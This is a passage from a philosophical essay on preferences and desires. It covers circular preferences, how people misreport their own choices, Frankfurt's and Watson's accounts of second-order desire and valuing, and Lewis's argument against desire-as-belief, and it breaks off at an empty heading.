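In 1969 Tversky tried to produce circular preferences with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and he expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles was obvious, so he expected people to choose between those two by the odds. Someone who did both would prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. Tversky picked eight students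 out of eighteen because a preliminary session suggested that they chose in this way. He showed each of them all ten pairs twenty times, mixed in with other gambles. Most of the eight tended to show circular preferences.

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how this rule can mislead. A doctoral student lets his adviser choose where to meet. Two times out of three she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. By Tversky's rule her preferences are circular. But she picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching that day, and she teaches in different buildings on Mondays, Wednesdays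 and Fridays, so on any one day her ranking is consistent.

If a person always has some transitive ranking, though not always the same one, the proportions of her choices must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser's proportions give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Someone who chose the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time would score 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce that score, even though this person's choices would satisfy Tversky's rule. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to many sets of choices by people and animals, including some from experiments designed to produce circles, violations were about as rare as would be expected by chance.

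Later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not find his pattern, according to a 2016 review of the evidence in *Risky decision making*. A different design has produced circular preferences. For example, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three prizes with equal probability: X pays 2, 4 or 9, Y pays 1, 6 or 8, and Z pays 3, 5 or 7. X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible cases, Y pays more than Z in five, and Z pays more than X in five. Anyone who picks whichever lottery is likelier to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that circular preferences could be the most common pattern, even after allowing for the possibility that people's preferences were transitive but varied. So circular preferences probably do exist, but experimenters have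 to design their lotteries carefully to find them.

### Errors or improvisations

One interpretation is that people have stable preferences but report them badly, especially when the task is unfamiliar. Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback. Slovic came to think that people often have no preference to discover until someone asks for one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argued that they then work one out using whatever method the question suggests.

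An experimenter could tell these apart by putting the same comparison to a person in several ways and letting her practise with real consequences. If she has a settled ranking, her answers should converge on it wherever she starts, and she should recognise answers that depart from it as mistakes. If she is constructing a ranking as she answers, she should lean towards whichever option the task favours, and her final ranking should depend on her starting point.

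The bets give some support to each reading. Most of the errors go in the same direction, and the size of the prize strongly affects the prices people set but not the bets they choose, much as Slovic would predict. But repeated auctions reduce the reversals, which favours Plott, although bidders also learn what others are bidding and may simply move towards those bids. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of their 14 paid students and pressed them to be consistent, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, as if correcting a slip. Three changed theirs only after being shown the money pump, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

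Construction seems the better account of how people value a long shot in points, because few have had any reason to form a view about that. It is a much less plausible account of the sleeper's preference between being rested and being exhausted. Bensinger's claim is right if having a utility function means satisfying the axioms in every choice, however the options are described. Many people's choices may still come close to fitting a utility function for a limited range of familiar options, at least on a given day. Failing to fit one isn't necessarily foolish, either. Lichtenstein and Slovic decline to call their students irrational, since rough methods save effort and the world, unlike their experiment, is not usually arranged to exploit people who use them.

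### Explaining one's own choices

Consistent preferences would not guarantee self-knowledge. The sleeper could rank her evenings without contradiction and be wrong about why she ranks them that way.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about why they choose what they do. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one, but explained their choice by the qualities of the stockings. None of them mentioned position, and virtually all denied that it had played a part when the researchers asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about why people choose things, as a stranger would, rather than observing those causes directly, and that they are right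 when the ideas happen to fit.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers were asking participants for something they could not have known. An effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper saw just her own choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that the denials may have been true. If a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and keeps the latest pair unless it seems worse than the one before, she will tend to end up at the right, but she is choosing by comparison. The study does seem to show that people offer reasons that cannot be correct, since identical stockings don't differ in knit, but it doesn't show that the shoppers were wrong about which pair they preferred.

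*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this objection, because participants in its experiment compared options that really did differ. The researchers recruited 50 people who regularly handle email at work, and used a language model to help write 16 invented requests to a project manager. Each request was urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or novel. Each participant saw 15 pairs of requests and picked the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI system draft the reply, for a total of 750 choices. Participants then ranked the four features by importance.

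Participants put urgency first, but across the 16 requests it had a correlation of about zero with how often people wanted help. The effort of writing the reply had a correlation of 0.597 and was the only statistically significant predictor. Urgency came up in 20% of the reasons people gave straight after a choice, and in 66% of the accounts they gave at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent messages are stressful and so easy to remember, and that a deadline is a more respectable reason for wanting help than a dislike of hard work. If respectability is the explanation, some participants may have known their own motives and preferred not to report them.

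The gap is also smaller than it first appears. On a scale where 1 is most important, urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so as a group people rated them almost equally. The zero correlation may also hide some influence, because participants wanted help with urgent requests more when they were routine than when they were novel, and opposite effects in the two kinds of request would cancel out. With only 16 requests, the study could easily miss a moderate correlation in either direction. When Lai and colleagues tried to predict the choices from the features, weights based on people's rankings got 57.7% right, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on behaviour 61.3%. But the behavioural weights came from the same set of choices they were used to predict, and the ranking weights gave urgency 40% and effort 30%, a wider gap than the average ranks justify.

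The emails were also imaginary, and participants chose between them in a single session without anyone drafting anything for them. The study is decent evidence that people overstate urgency and understate effort when they explain such choices. Watching people and asking them both led to wrong predictions about two times in five, so the study is only weak evidence that watching predicts much better.

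### Recognising a choice and predicting a feeling

People can fail to recognise what they chose, as well as misjudge their reasons for choosing it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On a few trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the *rejected* photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even on a count that included suspicions they mentioned later. Some justified their choice by details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

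Participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so, although most of those who reported nothing also said later that they would have spotted such a trick. A bigger limitation is that the faces were strangers' and little depended on the choice, so someone with only a slight preference had little reason to remember it. But Hall and Johansson found something similar in 2012 with moral opinions. They secretly reversed statements in a questionnaire that 160 people had just filled in, and 69% accepted at least one of two reversals. In later work with faces, people who had accepted a swap tended to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again. This suggests that explaining a choice can help create the preference it is supposed to report, which further supports Slovic's view.

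People also have to predict their feelings, because they want many things partly for how those things will make them feel. Daniel Gilbert and Wilson argue that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strong the feeling will be or how long it will last. In a 1998 study with several colleagues, they asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or failing to get a permanent post. The professors expected failure to make them much less happy for several years, but people who had already been turned down were about as happy as those who had succeeded. The comparison is indirect because the people making the predictions were not the ones who reported how they felt afterward.

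Linda Levine and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2012. Researchers often ask people how they will feel about an event, then ask afterward how they feel in general. Someone may still be bitter about the lost job while having a pleasant week. When Levine's group asked about the event both times, the forecasts were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies without this flaw still find the exaggeration. The size of the error remains in dispute. The sleeper has an advantage over the professors because she has had hundreds of short nights to learn from. If she still expects tomorrow to be worse than it usually is, her lunchtime preference for eleven o'clock rests partly on a mistake, even though she reports it sincerely.

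## What is it to want to want something?

Even if the sleeper learned to forecast her mornings perfectly, she could still wish at midnight that she did not want another video. To wish this, she has to step back from her own desires. Frankfurt (2005) says people can take part in what goes on in their minds while also observing it from a distance. They may approve or disapprove of what they notice, and want to stay as they are or to be different. He thinks humans are probably the only creatures that can do this.

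Frankfurt set out his theory of second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson reprinted the paper in *Free Will* (1982), next to his own objection to it.

### From a desire to a will

Frankfurt begins by pointing out that we learn little from hearing that a man wants to do something. The man may feel nothing at the prospect, may not know that he wants to do it, or may sincerely deny wanting to. He may even prefer death to doing it. A desire to do something is a *first-order desire*, and a person can have many at once. Frankfurt uses *will* to mean the first-order desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would if he acted. A person's will can differ from what he intends. At half past ten the sleeper firmly intends to turn off the light at eleven, but if her desire for another video proves stronger, that desire is her will.

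A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire, and it need not concern the will. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He therefore wants to want the drug. He wants to feel inclined to take it, not just to have the sensations that go with a craving. But he does not want to take the drug, so giving it to him now might satisfy no desire of his. He may be wholeheartedly against taking it, and may sensibly arrange things so that he could not get any if the craving came.

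A *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act. This man must already want to concentrate, whereas Frankfurt's physician, who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, wants a desire he does not yet have. The man gets what he wants only if he acts on his desire to concentrate. He doesn't need to struggle for this or even think about it, just as some people who want to be kind are kind without effort.

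A person who turns her light off at eleven but still longs for her phone satisfies her second-order volition but not her second-order desire to be free of the longing.

Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions are what make someone a person. A creature that wanted to have certain desires, but did not care which of them it acted on, would not be a person. He concedes in a footnote that this usage is somewhat arbitrary, and that for some purposes it would be better to count such a creature as a person. He also doesn't require these volitions to be wise or moral. A person can form one on a whim, without seriously considering what is at stake, so a second-order volition may not amount to a value the person endorses.

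### Three addicts

Frankfurt's 1971 paper compares three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it.

The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt says that by forming this volition he *identifies* with that desire and makes it more truly his own. This is meant to explain how he can say that he takes the drug against his will and that the force moving him is not his own, even though the craving is one of his desires.

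The *wanton addict* may have the same two desires as the unwilling addict, but he doesn't care which of them wins. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug without asking whether he wants to be someone who acts on this craving. An observer who recorded only how much of the drug each man took could not tell them apart. Frankfurt uses the wanton to argue that being a person takes more than reasoning well about how to get what one wants. He counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and thinks adults sometimes act wantonly too.

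Frankfurt models free will on free action. Roughly, a person has freedom of action if she is free to do what she wants, and her will is free if she is free to have the will she wants. By this standard the unwilling addict's will is not free, because he cannot have the will he wants. The wanton lacks free will too, but this lack cannot be a problem for him, since there is no will he wants to have.

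The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will is not free either, because the craving would move him to take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. As Scanlon puts it, he acts on the desire he wants to act on only by coincidence. But Frankfurt holds that this man takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for it, since the craving moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to. Frankfurt uses the example to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have had a different will.

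Suppose someone else had deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Frankfurt thinks both of them might then be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people might each be fully responsible for a light going on if they flick separate switches at the same moment and either switch would have been enough. This is less convincing if the other person also produced the addict's delight in his addiction. Watson raises a similar worry about the citizens of *Brave New World*, who might have exactly the wills they want because somebody conditioned them to want those wills.

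The sleeper does not fit any of the three cases neatly. She is not a wanton, because she cares what she does, and a video is hardly irresistible. If she could have turned off the light, she seems to have been free to have the will she wanted, yet she did not have it. Frankfurt's terms are adequate for describing this failure but do not explain why it happens.

### Preferences about preferences

Decision theorists can represent a conflict like the unwilling addict's as a preference about preferences. Richard Jeffrey, who proposed the condition on incomplete rankings, did this in a paper in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). Let S stand for "he smokes" and A for "he abstains". Two things are true of Jeffrey's smoker:

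S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining, yet he would prefer to have the opposite preference. Jeffrey can express the second preference because he treats preference as a connective, which joins two sentences to make a third, as "if … then" does. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, compares it to the logical symbol for strict implication. "He smokes" and "he prefers smoking to abstaining" are both sentences, so either can go on one side of the connective. The result is another sentence, so preferences can have any number of levels.

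A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also consistently want to prefer abstaining, if he cares about what abstaining would be like. This may seem contradictory, because having that preference would presumably lead him to abstain, which he ranks below smoking. But suppose he assigns a utility of 3 to abstaining without a craving, 2 to smoking when he has one, and 1 to abstaining when he has one. While he has a craving, he compares 2 with 1 and smokes. If he could swap his preference for the opposite one, he would compare 3 with 2 and make the swap. These utilities don't show that he identifies with the second preference, since he may just want to be more comfortable.

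In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) proposed ranking a person's preference orderings. He objected to using a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, views about what should be done and actual choices. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that a person who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The economist John Harsanyi had already distinguished a person's ethical preferences from their subjective ones. But according to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen pointed out that having two orderings gives a person no basis for choosing when they conflict, a problem he meant the ranking to solve.

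For example, suppose the sleeper could turn the light off at eleven (E), watch videos for an hour (H) or watch them until one (L), and that a colleague has to do some of her work when she is tired. She might have three orderings:

- what she tends to choose: L ≻ H ≻ E;
- what is best for her: H ≻ E ≻ L;
- what she thinks she should do, given the burden on her colleague: E ≻ H ≻ L.

She might then rank the third ordering above the second, and the second above the first. This means she would rather act on her duty to her colleague than on her own interests, but would still rather act on her interests than do what she does now. No single ordering of the three evenings can express this, and neither does the formula for Jeffrey's smoker, because it only compares one preference with its reverse. Sen's method also distinguishes the sleeper from someone who makes the same choices and is content with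 the ordering behind them.

Without ties, she can order three evenings in six ways and rank those six orderings in 720 ways. Sen's method does not determine which of the 720 she should adopt. Sen meant it to express moral judgments, and someone with different judgments could use it equally well. It also doesn't explain why her ranking of the orderings should have any authority over the desire she acts on at midnight.

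### Only more desires

Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are only more desires. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt takes this last desire to show which side the addict himself is on. Watson asks why it isn't just another competing desire. The addict might not care whether it prevails, in which case he would be a wanton about his second-order volitions. A third-order volition would help only if he cared about that one, and so on without end.

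*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), a defence of Frankfurt's hierarchy, distinguishes this regress from a problem about authority. The regress problem is whether each volition needs a further volition to support it. The authority problem is why a desire should have any special standing just because it is about another desire. Frankfurt could solve the first without solving the second.

Both problems become practical when a person's second-order desires conflict. Suppose the sleeper wants to act on her desire for rest because she wants to be a considerate colleague. But she also wants to act on her desire for an hour to herself because she doesn't want to be someone who lives for her job. She can't tell from these second-order desires which of the two first-order desires she endorses, and her third-order desires could conflict in the same way.

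Frankfurt saw this difficulty in 1971, writing that someone with an unresolved conflict of this kind risks having no second-order volition at all, because she has no preference about which first-order desire should be her will. He thought a severe enough conflict destroys her as a person, either by paralysing her or by leaving her a helpless bystander to what she does. This may be true in extreme cases, but it seems too strong for the sleeper, who is stuck because she cares about both sides, unlike a wanton, who would not care about either.

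### Decisive commitment

Frankfurt's 1971 paper already contained his first reply to the regress. He admits that a person could go on asking whether she wants her latest desire until common sense or fatigue stops her. But he thinks she can also stop by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. A man who wants, without reservation, to act on his desire to concentrate has decided that there are no more questions to ask. Frankfurt says that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire. He doesn't think it matters much whether we say that it generates an endless series of confirming desires or makes asking about them pointless.

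Watson answers that if the commitment is just a refusal to form further higher-order desires, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, the explanation rests mainly on the commitment rather than on the hierarchy of desires. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and Watson thinks they generally do. They first ask what is most worth doing, and any wish about which desire should move them comes later.

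He seems to be right about both. The sleeper might decide the matter is settled because she has thought it through, or because it is late and she is sick of thinking about it. Frankfurt needs a way to distinguish these cases, and his 1971 paper does not provide one. A decisive commitment would end her conflict, but so would tossing a coin and refusing to reconsider.

### Wholeheartedness

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his earlier account had been "terribly obscure". Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt now compared identification to checking a sum. Someone adding up figures could check her answer, then check the check, and so on forever. But she can reasonably stop if her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Likewise, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds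 no conflict among them and has no reason to expect any.

This is a good answer for someone who has no doubts. Her reason to stop is that continuing would probably change nothing. She could be wrong about that, as could the person adding up the figures.

The comparison with checking a sum is less helpful for the sleeper with conflicting volitions, because her checks do not agree. Frankfurt says that when a person decides in favour of one desire, she makes it fully her own, and the desire she rejects becomes an "outlaw". If she decides without reservation, she is *wholehearted*. But a sum has a correct total, and there may be no correct answer when the sleeper decides between rest and time to herself.

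Holton (2009), in *Identification*, also doubts that decisions will make a person's desires consistent. Someone might decide for desire A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. She could avoid going round in circles by permanently rejecting the loser each time, but then the result would depend on where she began. She would end up with C if she started with A and B, but with A if she started with B and C, so a decision that stops the regress can still be arbitrary.

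It is also unclear whether deciding against a desire makes it any less one's own. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but also notices a jealous desire to injure him. Frankfurt thinks that if the man decides for the compliment, the conflict becomes one between the man himself and his jealousy, rather than between two of his desires. The philosopher David Velleman compares this man to Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the Rat Man made himself ill by trying to dissociate himself from his hatred. Frankfurt replies that the Rat Man repressed his hatred, whereas someone can reject a desire while remaining fully aware of it. The distinction is fair, but Peeters objects that a man who still feels the jealousy still has it, whether he wants it or not.

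Peeters reads the 1987 account as adding that a person must have decisive reasons for identifying with a desire. This would help with the problem of authority, but it would also suggest that the authority comes from the person's reasons. It is then hard to see what the order of the desire contributes.

### Satisfaction

By the time of *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt no longer believed that people could avoid ambivalence by an act of will. He now explained identification in terms of *satisfaction*, which he defined as a state of the whole mind with no tendency to change its condition. The sleeper would be satisfied with her desire for rest if nothing in her was inclined to change her state of mind. She would not need to form another desire in favour of the first.

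This stops the regress more convincingly than either of the earlier replies. If the sleeper has no inclination to change, that lack is not a further attitude, so it doesn't need a higher one to back it. The stopping point also isn't arbitrary, because she can't simply decide whether she has such an inclination.

The problem of authority is harder. Someone may have no inclination to change because she is depressed or exhausted, or because other people have trained her not to question anything. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that her lack of interest in change come from understanding and evaluating her own condition. But then much depends on that evaluation, and its authority also needs explaining. Watson answers that valuing something means judging it good, which is different from having a higher-order desire for it.

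Peeters thinks satisfaction is too weak a criterion for being a person and conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic to Frankfurt, arguing that critics who complain that his account lacks normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to understand how people can avoid being passive in how they care about things.

A person can also be satisfied with a desire without approving of it. Holton notes that to identify with a desire, in Frankfurt's sense, is to accept it, and that people can accept desires they consider trivial or do not endorse. The sleeper might come to accept her taste for late videos without thinking any better of it.

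If she still has conflicting second-order desires, then on the 1992 account she can decide to go to bed at eleven, but she can't make herself wholehearted about it just by deciding. One of the desires may fade with time, or she may be able to change her circumstances so that the two stop competing, perhaps by finding an hour for herself before dinner.

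## Is valuing a desire or a judgment?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes valuing something, which involves judging it good, from merely wanting it. He bases his alternative to Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires on this distinction.

Watson starts from the common idea that a person is free if she can do what she wants. This seems to make every intentional action free, even a kleptomaniac's thefts, because anyone who does something intentionally was able to do it. He replies that "what a person most wants" can mean either what she desires most strongly or what she values most. The kleptomaniac gets what he desires most strongly, but his own motivation keeps him from getting what he values most.

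This answer draws on an old disagreement about reason. David Hume thought that reason works out the facts and the means to a person's ends, but doesn't determine which ends to have. In decision-theoretic terms, it calculates expected utilities from a ranking that comes from somewhere else. Plato thought that reason also produces the ranking, and that judging something good already involves some desire for it. Watson defends only this part of Plato's view.

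### Two systems

A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, leads her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal. If someone claimed to value honesty but never felt any inclination to be honest, we would doubt the claim. But they need not match completely. On a bad night, the sleeper's valuational system leads her to judge that she should turn off the light, while her motivational system keeps her watching.

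Wanting and valuing can diverge in two ways. Someone may want a thing that she doesn't value at all. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no value in injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Or someone may value a thing, but want it more strongly than her estimate of its value warrants. The sleeper is in this position if she thinks an hour of videos is worth something but less than an hour of rest. Sarah, who stays up for reruns she doesn't even like, may be closer to the squash player.

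A person can have a lasting desire and see no value in satisfying it. Watson compares a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with one who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him. The second man sees some value in sex and counts giving it up as a loss, though one worth bearing, while the first sees no loss. Watson admits that an unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant, which gives even the first man a reason to do something about it. But this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, which he could do by taking a cold shower as well as by having sex.

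The difference between valuing and merely wanting doesn't lie in what a person wants. She may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating or because she wants to be well nourished, and an observer would see her eat the same meal in each case. Watson also doesn't think appetites are bad. Many people would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules nourished them and they never felt hungry again. They value eating partly because it satisfies an appetite, and they value having the appetite too.

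### Desires that pass for values

Watson identifies a person's values with the ends and principles she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He concedes that few people have anything so well worked out, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

The moment has to be cool because a desire can influence a person's judgment while it lasts. At midnight the sleeper may sincerely think that one more video is worth being tired for, though she disagreed at lunchtime and will disagree again tomorrow. The value of eating ordinarily depends on appetite too, but someone who has just eaten can still think that eating is worthwhile when one is hungry. The sleeper holds her midnight opinion only while the desire influences her. Alcohol can affect judgment in a similar way.

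If her judgment changes at midnight, her two systems agree at that moment, and on Watson's theory the only conflict is between her midnight judgment and the values she holds at other times. Which times count as cool therefore matters a great deal. Lunchtime seems a better candidate than midnight. The next morning is more doubtful, because she may be tired and cross, and overrate sleep just as she overrated videos the night before.

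Upbringing can also produce an attitude that looks like a value but isn't one. Watson describes someone who was raised to think that people should always avoid divorce, and who still recoils from it although she sees no justification for continuing her marriage. Her aversion resembles a value more than hunger does, because she expresses it in words such as "wicked" and feels guilty when she goes against it. But if it rests only on her upbringing and not on her present judgment, Watson classes it with the appetites. The sleeper's rule about eleven o'clock might be like this, depending on whether she would defend it now, having thought about it. She learned the rule from her parents, but people learn many of their genuine values that way.

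Watson objected that Frankfurt's higher-order desires are only more desires, and a critic could similarly ask Watson what is special about judgments. Watson answers that a person cannot step back from all her values at once. She can reject one only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all she would have no point of view from which to act. This is a good argument that she needs some values, but it helps less when two of them conflict. Watson allows that some of these conflicts may have no resolution.

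### Embracing what one does not judge best

By 1987 Watson himself had come to doubt that valuing something is the same as judging it good. A person can judge something valuable without caring about it, as many people do with opera. She can also throw herself into something because it is fun or thrilling, without judging it best and without regret. Suppose the sleeper says, "I'd be better off in bed, but I love these nights and I'm not sorry." She is acting against her judgment, but unlike the squash player, she is not acting on a desire that is alien to her.

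She denies that she judged the late night best. One could insist that she must have, since she counted the fun as a good thing, but if wholeheartedly doing something always proves that a person judged it best, then the theory no longer explains what she stands for in terms of her judgments. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, makes a related complaint that the agent in much of the philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. Watson's 1975 theory partly escapes this complaint, since the squash player wants something that he doesn't think good in any way, but it still doesn't allow people to stand behind a choice that they think second best.

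In *Valuing and the Will*, the philosopher Michael Bratman proposes that valuing involves policies about what to treat as a reason when deciding what to do. A policy is a kind of plan, a general intention such as the intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. The sleeper might have a policy of treating tomorrow's tiredness as a reason to stop watching, and of giving no weight to the thought that she has ruined the night anyway. Such a policy determines what she should take into account but leaves open what she should do on each occasion.

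The proposal works well where judgment doesn't settle the choice. Someone who chooses the clarinet over the law in Raz's example may adopt a policy of giving music more weight than money or status. She then values music in a way that she doesn't value the law, without ever having judged music superior. Bratman thinks such policies can represent where a person stands because they help to organise her life over time. Unlike a passing craving, they let her make a plan on Monday and rely on herself to carry it out on Friday.

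A person's policies can also differ from her judgments. She might keep treating her family's reputation as a reason for acting long after she has stopped believing it matters. Watson's account implies that she no longer values it, while a policy account suggests that in some sense she does, at least until she notices the policy and drops it. Policies don't seem to explain the case of the sleeper who loves her late nights, unless she has made a policy of them, so Bratman's account answers only part of Watson's doubt.

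### Desiring to desire

Lewis (1999) gives a different account of valuing in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. He defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Whatever those conditions are, the definition is of no use without an account of what it is to value something.

Lewis considers whether valuing could be a belief. The obvious candidate is the belief that the thing is a value. But then a value would be defined as something we would believe to be a value, which is circular. He could avoid the circle by choosing another belief, such as that the thing would make people healthier. A person could believe that and still be indifferent to the thing, or even against it, so valuing would not necessarily be a favourable attitude. Lewis wants a conceptual link between value and motivation, so he turns to desire.

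However, valuing something differs from desiring it. Lewis describes a thoughtful addict who wants his high but hates himself for wanting it. He doesn't want an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he wishes he did. Lewis concludes that the addict values sobriety, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this view, the sleeper values rest if she wants to want it, even when she feels no desire for it at midnight.

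Frankfurt's physician is a problem for Lewis's account, because he wants to want a drug that he doesn't value. A defender of Lewis could answer that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake, and the physician wants the craving as a means to being a better doctor. The opposite problem is that someone may value her health without ever having thought about her desires. The defender could reply that she has the second-order desire without being aware of it, which is possible but hard to check.

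Lewis published his account in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. Smith's contribution treats evaluative judgments as beliefs and argues that they are necessarily connected with desire. People deliberate to decide what to do, which would make no sense if someone could conclude that an option is desirable and coherently add, "So what?" Giving her a general desire to do desirable things doesn't solve the problem, because if one judgment that something is desirable can fail to move her, so can the judgment that it is desirable to do desirable things. It is also unclear how deliberating could give her the general desire.

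The philosopher Michael Stocker pointed out that people who are tired, ill or in despair can see clearly what is good and have no wish to pursue it. Smith accepts this, but holds that reason requires a person who judges an option desirable to have some motivation to choose it. People whose condition has removed that motivation are to that extent irrational. This would answer Lewis's worry that valuing might turn out not to be a favourable attitude, because a rational person who believed an option desirable would also desire it, even though the belief would not itself be a desire.

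Smith gives another argument for treating valuing as a belief. How sure people are that something is valuable can vary independently of how important they think it is. The sleeper may be certain that a tidy kitchen matters slightly, and unsure whether her job matters a great deal or hardly at all. A belief can easily vary in both ways, but a desire seems to vary only in strength. According to an abstract on Smith's argument, someone who thinks that valuing is desiring to desire could try to account for both using the strengths of two desires. The strength of the second-order desire would correspond to how sure a person is that something is valuable, and the strength of the desire she wants to have would correspond to how important she thinks it is. The match looks imperfect, because the sleeper could be quite certain that tidiness matters slightly, yet have only a feeble wish to want a tidy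 kitchen, since so little depends on it.

### The case against desire as belief

Lewis also had a formal argument against the idea that beliefs about what is good rationally require matching desires. Like Hume, he thought it takes a desire to move someone to act. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between two candidates for a philosophy job. He would love to have Neiss as a colleague, but he votes for the disagreeable Meane, a slightly better philosopher, because he believes that would be best. A belief seems to have moved him against his desires. Lewis replied that some desires are warm, such as the desire for Neiss's company, and others are cold, such as the desire to hire the best candidate, but cold desires can also move people to act.

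Lewis's opponents might say that in a rational person the cold desire has to follow from the belief. Lewis stated this as an equation. Let V(A) be how strongly a person desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P be her degree of belief. Let Å, which philosophers pronounce "A-halo", be the proposition that A is good. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that for every A,

V(A) = P(Å).

This claim concerns only rational people. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that if it were about ordinary psychology, akrasia would be enough to refute it, without a formal argument.

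The argument adds an assumption called *Invariance*, that how desirable a person finds A doesn't depend on how likely she thinks it is. Learning that A is true should therefore make no difference to it. If V′ and P′ stand for her desires and beliefs after she learns A, then V′(A) = V(A). A rational person also updates by *conditionalisation*, which means that her new degree of belief in a proposition equals her old degree of belief in it given what she has learned. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, it follows that

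P(Å) = V(A) = V′(A) = P′(Å) = P(Å | A).

So A and "A is good" must always be probabilistically independent, meaning that whether A is true makes no difference to how likely it is that A is good. But ordinary learning can make them dependent.

Suppose the sleeper has an early meeting tomorrow. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the meeting having been cancelled and 0.5 to cancelling it being good, and she treats the two as independent. Then a well-informed colleague tells her, "Either they've cancelled it, or it would be good if they did." This rules out one of the four possibilities and leaves the other three equally likely.

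| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Cancelled, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not cancelled, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not cancelled, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that cancelling is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the meeting has been cancelled, the probability that this is good is still 1/2, because the cancellation alone makes the colleague's remark true. Under the thesis, she should desire the cancellation to degree 2/3 now and to degree 1/2 once she learns that it has happened. But invariance requires these two degrees to be the same.

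Requiring only that desire and belief be nearly equal wouldn't help either. If both probabilities had started at 0.1, the remark would have raised the probability that cancelling is good to about 0.53, but the probability that it is good given that the meeting was cancelled would have stayed at 0.1. The conflict disappears if she is already certain about everything or doesn't care about anything, as the title of another paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, suggests, but few people are like that.

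### Replies to Lewis

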